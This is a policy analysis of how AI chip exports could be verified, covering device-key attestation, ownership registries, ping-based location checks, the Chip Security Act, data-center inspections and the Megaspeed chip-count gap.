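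1. During manufacture, the maker puts a private key in the chip. It also signs a certificate, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
2. The maker enters the chip in a registry with its first owner. At each sale, the seller and buyer report the new owner.
3. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a fresh random number *n*.
4. The chip returns a report *m*, with details such as its model and firmware, and a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n*, *m*).
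5. The verifier checks *s* with the public key, checks the certificate, and looks up who is supposed to have the chip.

Each challenge uses a new random number so that an owner cannot record the chip's reply, sell the chip and pass later checks by playing back the recording. With a 256-bit random number, the chance that an old reply fits a new challenge is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Nvidia's current data-center chips already support everything on this list except the registry. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100 does this from patents, talks, open-source driver code and experiments, since Nvidia publishes little about the design. Nvidia burns a unique device key into fuses on the chip during manufacturing. The device key certifies a second key, which the chip derives at startup and uses to sign its reports. The certificates form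 a chain of five that ends with Nvidia's root certificate. A careful verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies it, and checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Nvidia also planned these features for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the documentation for these checks, lists what a verifier can learn. The results include whether the random number matched, whether the signature was valid, the chip's model, its firmware and driver versions, and a unique ID, but not the chip's owner or location. Nvidia built the feature for cloud customers, who already know whom they are renting from.

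Keys have an advantage over stickers because they identify individual chips rather than the server. A typical server has one serial number on its case and eight AI chips inside, each with its own key. If someone moves the chips to another case, their keys still identify them.

### Where signed replies would have exposed the dummies

If a registry had existed in 2024 and Supermicro had entered every chip it sold to Company-1, the orders would still have looked fine. The chips were genuine and Company-1 had bought them, so the registry would have contained the same false claim that Company-1 was the end user. No one would have noticed the repacking either, because a chip in a box has no power and can't sign anything.

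Signed replies would have helped in the August audit. A dummy has no device key, so it can't answer a challenge. There were thousands of dummies in the warehouse, so an auditor who tested a handful of servers of their own choosing would very probably have found one. Using a hair dryer to move stickers in December would also have been useless, because the device keys would not have moved with them.

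But these dummies didn't work, so an auditor could have detected them by plugging one in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends roughly this, along with checking the labels for signs of tampering and checking the identities of company representatives against a list submitted in advance. Cryptography helps more against better decoys, such as working servers with cheaper chips inside, or genuine servers that someone relabels and moves to a second warehouse for another audit.

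A "friendly" auditor could skip the test or falsely report a pass, so Nvidia or BIS should send the challenge and receive the reply directly. Even then, a valid reply proves only that the real chip is switched on and reachable. The chip could be in China, with someone in the warehouse relaying the messages. To rule this out, the auditor would have to cut the server off from outside networks during the test or time the reply, as in ping-based location verification.

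An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a storage warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling, so an inspector might have to take a sample of servers to a data center to test them.

Regular remote checks could have raised suspicion earlier. The $510 million worth of servers left in April and May, and the audit took place in August. If Company-1 had been required to have each chip respond to a challenge within a month of delivery, by June it would have had to explain why hundreds of servers had not responded.

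### Silent chips and unreported sales

A chip may fail to reply for innocent reasons, however. A letter from Senator Cotton's office about Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes in a Malaysian data center. A list of chips that haven't replied wouldn't distinguish these from chips sold in China and running offline. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centers have no outside connection, for security reasons. A deadline for switching on each chip would reduce the number of unexplained cases, provided that owners who miss it can show the chip to an inspector instead. Inspectors would then have to use the registry to decide which sites to visit, and check there whether the remaining chips are present.

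Unreported transfers are harder to deal with because a chip cannot detect who owns it. If Company-1 sells a server to its neighbor without reporting the sale, the chips will still give valid replies and the registry will still list Company-1. A buyer could also take over the whole company, in which case there may be no chip transfer to report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections to check that the registered owner still controls each device. Legal liability could also help. If the registered owner remained responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed the transfer, as happens with cars in many countries, honest sellers would have a reason to report sales, though a front company that expects to disappear within a year would not.

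### Dishonest insiders and stolen keys

A registry gives smugglers more people to bribe. A corrupt employee could approve a false transfer, or record a diverted chip as scrapped so that nobody would look for it. This risk is plausible, since a senior executive at Supermicro allegedly got around his own company's compliance team. Requiring two people to approve each change would help, as would a log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal to record chips on a blockchain. A blockchain makes entries difficult to change later, but it doesn't stop someone from making a false one.

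Insiders at the manufacturer could do more damage. Nvidia runs its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates used to verify a device's identity. For its network switch trays, Nvidia describes a hierarchy in which a root authority certifies an intermediate one, which certifies several issuers at each factory. If a dishonest employee at one of these issuers could get a certificate for a key that wasn't in a real device, a decoy with that key would pass the signature check. A registry would reveal the decoy only if it had an independent count of the devices that left the factory.

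An outsider could also try to extract the key from a real chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for Nvidia's feature excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package and probing the connections inside, as highly impractical. That is reasonable in a cloud data center, where a customer is worried about a prying administrator. But a smuggler owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for months.

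Someone who extracted a chip's key could make an ordinary computer respond as if it were the chip, while the real chip went to China. But each key covers only one chip, so doing this at scale would be slow unless a flaw exposed many keys at once. Nvidia can revoke a certificate once it learns that a key has leaked, and responses from two places using the same key would be an obvious sign of a leak. That sign would not appear if the real chip stayed offline, because only the copy would respond.

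### Chips that no registry lists

Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. This case shows the limits of identity features most clearly, because the chips contained no US designer's key and no registry of American products would have listed them. According to CNAS, TSMC was under investigation for its role as of June 2025.

A registry could instead start at the foundry and list every advanced chip that leaves the production line. It would have included the 2 million chips, but under the front company's name. TSMC would still have needed to find out who was behind its customer, and the 2025 BIS rule for foundries now gives it more reason to do so. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding random inspections of chip factories to check that they aren't producing unregistered AI chips. China is unlikely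 to allow such inspections in its own factories unless it has signed a treaty.

Older, unregistered chips are another gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware in one training run. A developer could therefore add old chips to new, registered ones and exceed a compute threshold without the regulator noticing. The paper argues that a registry covering a large fraction of all compute would still be hard to evade by spreading a run over many sites, because a distributed run is less efficient and needs more chips in total.

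### Who would run a registry and what it would reveal

The database would be easy to build. Ten million entries of a kilobyte each come to 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and locations to a central regulator and update the entry at every sale, and estimates that it could be ready in less than a year. CNAS proposed more narrowly that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Neither proposal needs new hardware. Device keys would make the entries checkable, but the reports would provide most of the custody information.

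Nvidia could start soonest, since it already issues the certificates and knows its direct buyers. But it would be policing its own customers, and AMD would presumably not want to send its sales data to a competitor. BIS can compel companies to report, but its budget was $191 million in 2025, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the agency's technology as outdated. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Private auditors could do some of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

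Several proposals would track chips across national borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied states set up a registry where chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's ownership history, location and declared purpose, which customs agencies would check against shipments. The United States and China would probably not trust each other to run such a database, so a treaty between them would need an international body or two registries that inspectors could compare.

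A complete registry would show how much compute every company has, where it is and how quickly it is growing, and a single leak could expose all of it. Malaysia's request for the names of its own chip importers suggests that host states might welcome some of this information. But companies would worry about competitors seeing their data, and governments would worry about revealing the chips in their military and intelligence facilities.

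The registry could limit the exposure cryptographically by storing a sealed commitment to the owner's name, a string of characters that reveals nothing by itself but that the owner can later prove matches the name. An investigator with a suspicious chip could then require its registered owner to come forward, without being able to browse everyone else's holdings. That may be enough for export controls, which usually involve tracing particular chips, but it would not be enough for a treaty that limits how much compute each state may have, because someone would need to add up the chips by owner.

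## Checking where a chip is by signal timing or by visit

A registry can list an address for every chip, but someone still has to check that the chips are there. Location verification is this check, done with the owner's cooperation. A rough location is enough for many export rules, for example that a chip is within a few hundred kilometers of Singapore.

Tracking an object does not require its holder's consent. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had put tracking devices in server shipments at high risk of diversion. IAPS proposes a milder approach in which owners prove their chips' approximate location and nobody monitors the chips unilaterally.

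A location check also leaves the chip running as before, whereas geofencing limits what a chip can do outside a set boundary. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing alongside satellite positioning and ping-based checks, which makes the three easy to confuse.

### How a reply time limits distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server sends a chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. If the reply takes a time *t*, the signal has covered the distance *d* twice, and it cannot have traveled faster than light (*c*, about 300,000 km per second). So

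d ≤ c × t / 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server (300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2), whatever route the signal took. Light travels through glass fiber at only about two-thirds of its full speed, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal went by fiber. Radio links carry signals at nearly full speed, so a cautious enforcer would use the 1,500 km limit for anyone who might build a special fast link.

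The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. The chip also takes time to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit.

A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it is in Malaysia, a smuggler would need its reply to arrive sooner than light could carry it. The chip can't reply early, because it doesn't know the random number yet, and another machine in Malaysia can't reply for it without the chip's device key.

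A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The server can send many challenges and keep the shortest time. With several servers, each reply time sets the radius of a circle around that server, and the chip must be inside every circle. Delaying replies makes the circles larger, but the chip's true location stays inside their overlap.

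### Singapore and northern Vietnam

Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip in the same city as the server should reply in a few milliseconds, so even a mediocre connection leaves enough margin to rule out mainland China. The check is much worse at detecting a move to Johor in Malaysia, just across the strait, although the November 2026 rule can require a license for that move too.

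Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border. To exclude China, a server in Hanoi would need the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes a millisecond, the circle of possible locations has a radius of at least 150 km and crosses the border. Adding servers elsewhere doesn't help, because the same extra millisecond enlarges every circle. Engineers could subtract the signing time if it is predictable, or have the chip reply immediately and sign afterward. The network route between the server and the chip would still have to be very direct.

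IAPS suggests placing landmark servers more densely near the borders of restricted countries. This matters in Vietnam, one of the countries through which C4ADS found restricted chips moving to China. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That could be enough to show that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, but it isn't enough for a chip in a border-town warehouse, and it can't distinguish one data center from its neighbor.

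### CSET's comparison of five methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed comparison of ways to check a chip's location. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about it that October in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The study covers five kinds of method. Inspectors can visit a site, examine it by video, or have owners mail hardware in. Owners can run inventory management software that keeps count of their chips. The fifth kind, geolocation, includes satellite positioning (GPS), inference from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

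CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. GPS, for example, works poorly inside a building full of metal racks, and a local transmitter can imitate its signals.

IAPS has a higher opinion of video than CSET does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats it as a cheaper alternative to a visit, but warns that owners could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI. The two disagree partly because CSET was asking which methods a company should be able to use to satisfy a legal duty, whereas IAPS would use video as one of several checks. For a legal duty, CSET's stricter view seems right, because fake video is getting cheaper and better. But visits can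 be fooled too. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly got dummy servers past people in the warehouse.

To choose between the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In each scenario, it modeled each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method could be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

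The ten million scenarios are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they are all runs of one model with different inputs and so share its assumptions. The result should depend heavily on the price of a visit, the number of chips at each site, and the chance that a late or missing reply reveals a diverted chip. Its direction is still easy to believe, because a hundredth visit costs about as much as the first, while a server that has queried one chip can query thousands more at almost no extra cost. CSET also expects pings to scale better as the number of deployed chips grows.

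Chips per dollar is also only one way to keep score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 chips are missing from 20 of 1,000 foreign sites:

| | Yearly cost | Share detected | Chips detected | Chips per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every site at $20,000 each | $20 million | 80% | 16,000 | 0.8 |
| Ping every chip | $5 million | 40% | 8,000 | 1.6 |

In this example, pings cost half as much as visits per chip found, but they find half as many chips. An agency with a small budget would start with pings, while one that mainly wanted to find as many chips as possible might pay for both. Visits also give stronger evidence, because a visit can show that a rack is empty, while a late or missing reply to a ping is only a reason to investigate. CSET therefore recommends using pings and following up leads with inspections. In the example, visiting only 50 suspicious sites would cost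 $1 million instead of $20 million.

CSET expects location verification, the option it prefers, to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. A ping can't show who is using a chip, and some controlled chips lack the secure area needed for signing. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

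CSET's recommendations address some of the weaknesses. They would make one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales, and for verifying it. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. Companies could at first choose any method that met the four criteria, and BIS could narrow the choice after a testing period.

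### What the system would cost

IAPS estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". The difference probably comes from what each system includes, such as the number of landmark servers. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers.

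A budget of $1 million over four years would provide about $6,400 per server per year for 39 servers, or $500 for 500 servers. The first amount could plausibly cover rented machines and some maintenance, but the second would leave almost nothing for staff or security. More servers would improve accuracy. If servers were spread evenly over the world's land, each of 39 would cover an area about 2,200 km across, compared with about 600 km for each of 500. A real network would place them near data centers and sensitive borders, so it would probably need fewer than an even spread would.

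Neither system is much use without people to follow up. The IAPS figure is for a system that produces location data, and BIS would still need investigators.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The update would use the chip's confidential-computing features, which include attestation.

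Nvidia introduced a free tool called Fleet Intelligence the same year. It estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia promoted it in May mainly as a way for customers to view their chips around the world, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

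On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the wider compliance program a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

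The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chip counts don't match, imported more than that. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for companies that refuse. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence reportedly works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, which would leave out the H100 even though it has a device key.

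Fleet Intelligence also gives the customer a larger role than CSET would. The customer installs the software and uses it to produce evidence for an audit. This can help an honest cloud company clear itself quickly, but a dishonest one might leave out some servers, and an auditor would need an independent list of its purchases to notice. Nvidia has such a list for its direct sales, and it can refuse to sell more chips to a company whose reports don't match it.

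Customers may have their own reasons to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the US server company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the tool if this helped its customers get approved for chips. BIS could encourage this by making the tool, or something stronger, a condition of export licenses.

### The Chip Security Act

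Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill covered chips and computers in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

The Chip Security Act, often described as a chip-tracking bill, doesn't require pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms and specifically includes periodic on-site audits. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. A company attestation here is the company's own statement, which is much weaker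 evidence than a statement signed by a chip.

Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and it would decide which mechanism qualifies. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that were feasible when the Act became law. A strict Commerce Department could use this text to build something like CSET's system, while a lenient one could accept companies' own statements, which would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

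The Act's best chance of passing this year is as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the two. Senators are considering adding three chip bills to the defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for stronger chip restrictions on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not released a final text as of December 5.

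### Whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America, he said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, at least that the company thinks it can collect useful location data from its newer chips.

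Others had already demonstrated the basic technique on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. The association's objection is more persuasive when applied to scale and deadlines, since no one has run such a system across several manufacturers and millions of chips while some owners tried to defeat it.

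Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that useful location data would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This may be true of tracking every chip in real time. Running a few hundred servers to check which country a chip is in would be a much smaller project, though investigating alarms abroad would still need the cooperation that the article presents as unlikely.

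### Whether it would make chips less secure

Mark Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about cybersecurity. The chip would sign its replies inside its trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects a customer's data even from the company operating the machine. Dalton argues that adding a network path to this area would create a vulnerability in the part of the chip that customers rely on for protection.

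The size of this risk depends on the design. An H100 can already produce signed reports for outside verifiers, with ordinary software on the server carrying the messages. A location check could use the same route, so it would not necessarily need a new connection into the protected area. It might still need new firmware there, and a mistake in that firmware could affect every customer who uses the chip for confidential work. CSET considered signing by software, firmware or hardware. It recommended firmware because software, though cheapest, is the least secure, and hardware, though most secure, would not cover chips already in use. Dalton calls firmware the least bad choice, which is probably fair.

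He also warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with network delays. These attacks can make a chip that is where it should be look distant or unresponsive, and enough false alarms could hide a real one, but they can't make a distant chip look close. His point that smugglers could keep chips where the location estimate is ambiguous is harder to answer, as the arithmetic for Hanoi shows.

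Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" and "backdoors" in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate. There is therefore some reason to see location checks as a first step toward remote control of chips, even though the current bill doesn't go that far.

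Supporters' case is stronger on flexibility. CAIS Action Fund notes that on-site audits would work for data centers with no outside connection, and that companies rather than the government would do the verifying. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also praises the bill for letting companies choose their method. But unless Commerce adopts something like CSET's four criteria, companies might choose a method that doesn't work.

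### Chips in transit, in storage or offline

Much of the alleged diversion in the US court cases happened before the chips were installed in a rack, when they could not have responded to a ping. Hidden trackers can monitor a few suspicious shipments, but they only show where the attached box or server is, and a smuggler who finds one can leave it behind.

Very large numbers of chips can be hidden in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had allowed some H200s in but had not approved imports on a large scale. Measured by raw arithmetic speed, this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A landmark server would get no reply from these chips whether they were in Hong Kong, on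 a truck or in a warehouse in Guangzhou. Only shipping records or someone with access to the warehouse could establish where they were.

Silence can still be a useful lead. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, of which 5,000 are running offline in China and 20,000 are silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs or military secrecy. A silent chip then has a 20% chance of having been diverted, compared with 0.5% for a chip chosen at random. That is too low to justify an accusation, but inspecting silent chips would find diverted ones 40 times as often as inspecting chips at random. The chance is higher if 500 chips from the same order have never replied since delivery.

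A smuggler could claim to be running an offline data center, but would then at least have to show an inspector some working chips.

Location checks don't detect remote use, since rented chips reply promptly and from the right place. Only the cloud provider's customer records might reveal who is using them.

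## What an inspection of a data center can establish

Inspectors at a data center can count chips that never respond to pings. But "passed inspection" can mean very different things, depending on whether the inspectors only counted the equipment or also tested it, traced its connections and examined the site's records and staff.

### Boxes, chips, cables and logs

An inspector who only counts servers learns that about the expected number of server-shaped boxes was in the building that day. The count would include dummy servers, which is allegedly why they were built in the Supermicro case.

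Authentication establishes whether the boxes contain the right chips. The inspector can read serial numbers, open a case, or time a known computation that a cheaper chip would take too long to finish. None of these tests can reliably distinguish the site's own H100 from one borrowed from another site and relabeled, but a reply signed with the chip's device key can.

The network shows how many chips could work on one job. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the connections between devices, memory and operations per second among the things a verifier can measure. Sixteen thousand chips on one fast network could train a large model much more efficiently than the same chips split into sixteen groups with only slow links between them. An inspector who follows the cables can therefore estimate the site's capacity for large runs, but technicians can change the cabling after the visit.

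Logs and interviews come closest to showing what the chips did. Scheduling software records which account used which chips and when, and technicians may remember a large job. But this evidence comes from the people being inspected. An auditor can compare the logs with invoices and electricity bills, or interview employees separately. These checks are more likely to prove that a record is false than that it is complete. Examining logs and interviewing staff is also the most intrusive part of a visit. Wasil and colleagues warn that on-site inspections raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, which affect what a state will accept.

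### Why a visit leaves use largely open

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory. Tiny particles of uranium can stay on surfaces for years, and their mix of isotopes shows how far the plant enriched the material. An operator who wanted to hide this would have to clean the whole building and might still miss some particles.

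A forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in the chips that ran it. An H100 that has spent three months training an illegal model is physically the same as one that has spent them answering customers' questions, and its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The trained model is a file that the operator can copy to a portable drive and then delete from the data center. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. The operator can delete the logs too, since they are also files.

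Inspectors who arrive during a training run can see that the chips are busy, but to know whether the program is allowed they would need to examine it, and it is often what the operator least wants to show. They can therefore prove more easily that a site could have broken a rule than that it did. This is enough for some rules. If a treaty required states to declare every cluster above a certain size, an undeclared cluster would be a breach regardless of what it had computed.

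*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that states could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme it describes would require much more than visits, because engineers would have to build special-purpose verification devices and install them in data centers, and the parties would need a mutually verified data center that could run checks without exposing anyone's secrets.

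### How many servers to test

An inspector doesn't have to test every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are fakes, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one. The size of the site hardly matters, since 59 tests work about as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,000, and a site with 200 would need about 51.

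But the inspector also has to recognize a fake. If the test exposes a fake with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ, and the number of tests needed for a 95% chance rises:

| Share of servers that are fake | Tests needed if the test always works | Tests needed if it catches half of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If *q* is zero, no number of tests is enough. For example, if someone has moved the serial-number stickers from the real chips onto dummies, an inspector who only reads the stickers could check the whole building and find nothing wrong.

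The formula also assumes that inspectors pick machines at random from the whole site. If the operator steers them toward one hall, the result applies only to that hall, so inspectors should draw the sample from the seller's list of serial numbers and insist on seeing those machines.

Sampling is good at finding large substitutions but often misses small ones. If someone has replaced 10 of 2,000 servers, an inspector who tests 59 at random has only a 26% chance of finding a replacement, even if the tests make no errors. If the 10 servers have been removed and not replaced, a careful count will reveal it.

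### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is the best-known case of a count that doesn't match the records. The press report that Epoch AI quotes gives imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from the company's founding in 2023 to November 2025, against servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" that Nvidia cataloged at its sites. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI.)

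A material balance is a useful way to analyze the gap:

unaccounted for = opening stock + received − sent out − counted

Megaspeed started with no chips, so the number missing is 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000, minus any it legitimately sold, returned or scrapped. Neither figure includes that last quantity. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion, or roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents.

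The two counts also came from different sources. The import figure is based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries might have recorded it as an import. Nvidia counted servers and racks and converted them to processors, which may not be the unit used in the import figure. (A B200 contains two pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces would double the total.) Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's visits, or gone to buildings that Nvidia didn't visit. The import figure could also be too low, since customs records can miss shipments and the reported figure is a minimum.

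The mix of chips is more suspicious than the total. More than half of the imported chips were reportedly Blackwells, and Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of those. If they saw 5,000, at least 63,000 Blackwells were missing from the count. The other 81,000 chips that Nvidia counted would then be older models, but the import records list fewer than 68,000 of those. Missing chips can't explain that excess, so the records and the count must also differ in some other way, such as their dates or sources. Still, diversion to China would also produce a shortfall in the newest and most valuable chips.

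Thairath Online, a Thai news site, reports that Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. It also reports that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia could be right and the gap could still be real if Nvidia checked only the chips it had sold directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed bought servers through Aivres, a US subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but the import records continue until November.

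To settle the question, an investigator would need to compare the serial numbers in the import records with those of the chips at the sites, instead of comparing totals. This would identify each missing chip and any chip at the sites that has no import record.

US authorities have acted on suspicion of diversion but haven't publicly proved it. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a license for anything subject to US export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule without saying that any took place.

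A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips reportedly turned up at a Shanghai site with links to Megaspeed. The server maker Gigabyte called it a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025 (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to China. If the report is right, at least one rack moved, but its 72 chips are about 0.1% of the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

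### Material unaccounted for

The balance above is standard practice in nuclear inspection, where the result is called "material unaccounted for". The result is rarely zero at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment. At a Japanese plutonium fuel plant, the discrepancy had grown to about 70 kilograms by 1994, and the operator recovered most of it by dismantling and cleaning the equipment. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Because some discrepancy is normal, inspectors ask whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. At a large plant, a worrying amount of plutonium could be missing without exceeding that error.

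Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units and leave no residue in pipes. Two careful people who count the chips in the same room should get the same number. The expected amount unaccounted for is therefore zero, and any gap not caused by diversion has to come from the paperwork or from somewhere nobody looked. In principle, this makes a gap of 50,000 chips more informative than a proportionally equal gap at a plutonium plant. But the IAEA starts from declarations that a state must make in a set format, whereas the public accounting for Megaspeed combines customs data with a seller's catalog.

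### Random and scheduled visits

A scheduled visit can still expose a permanent loss. If 5,000 chips have gone to China and won't return, an inspector can find them missing unless the owner has borrowed replacements or built dummies. Advance notice gives a dishonest owner time to do this, so random timing is valuable.

Random timing also helps inspectors detect chips that are removed temporarily. If random visits come twice a year on average, and the chips are away for three months, the chance of a visit during that time is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. An owner who knew the dates could reduce that chance to zero.

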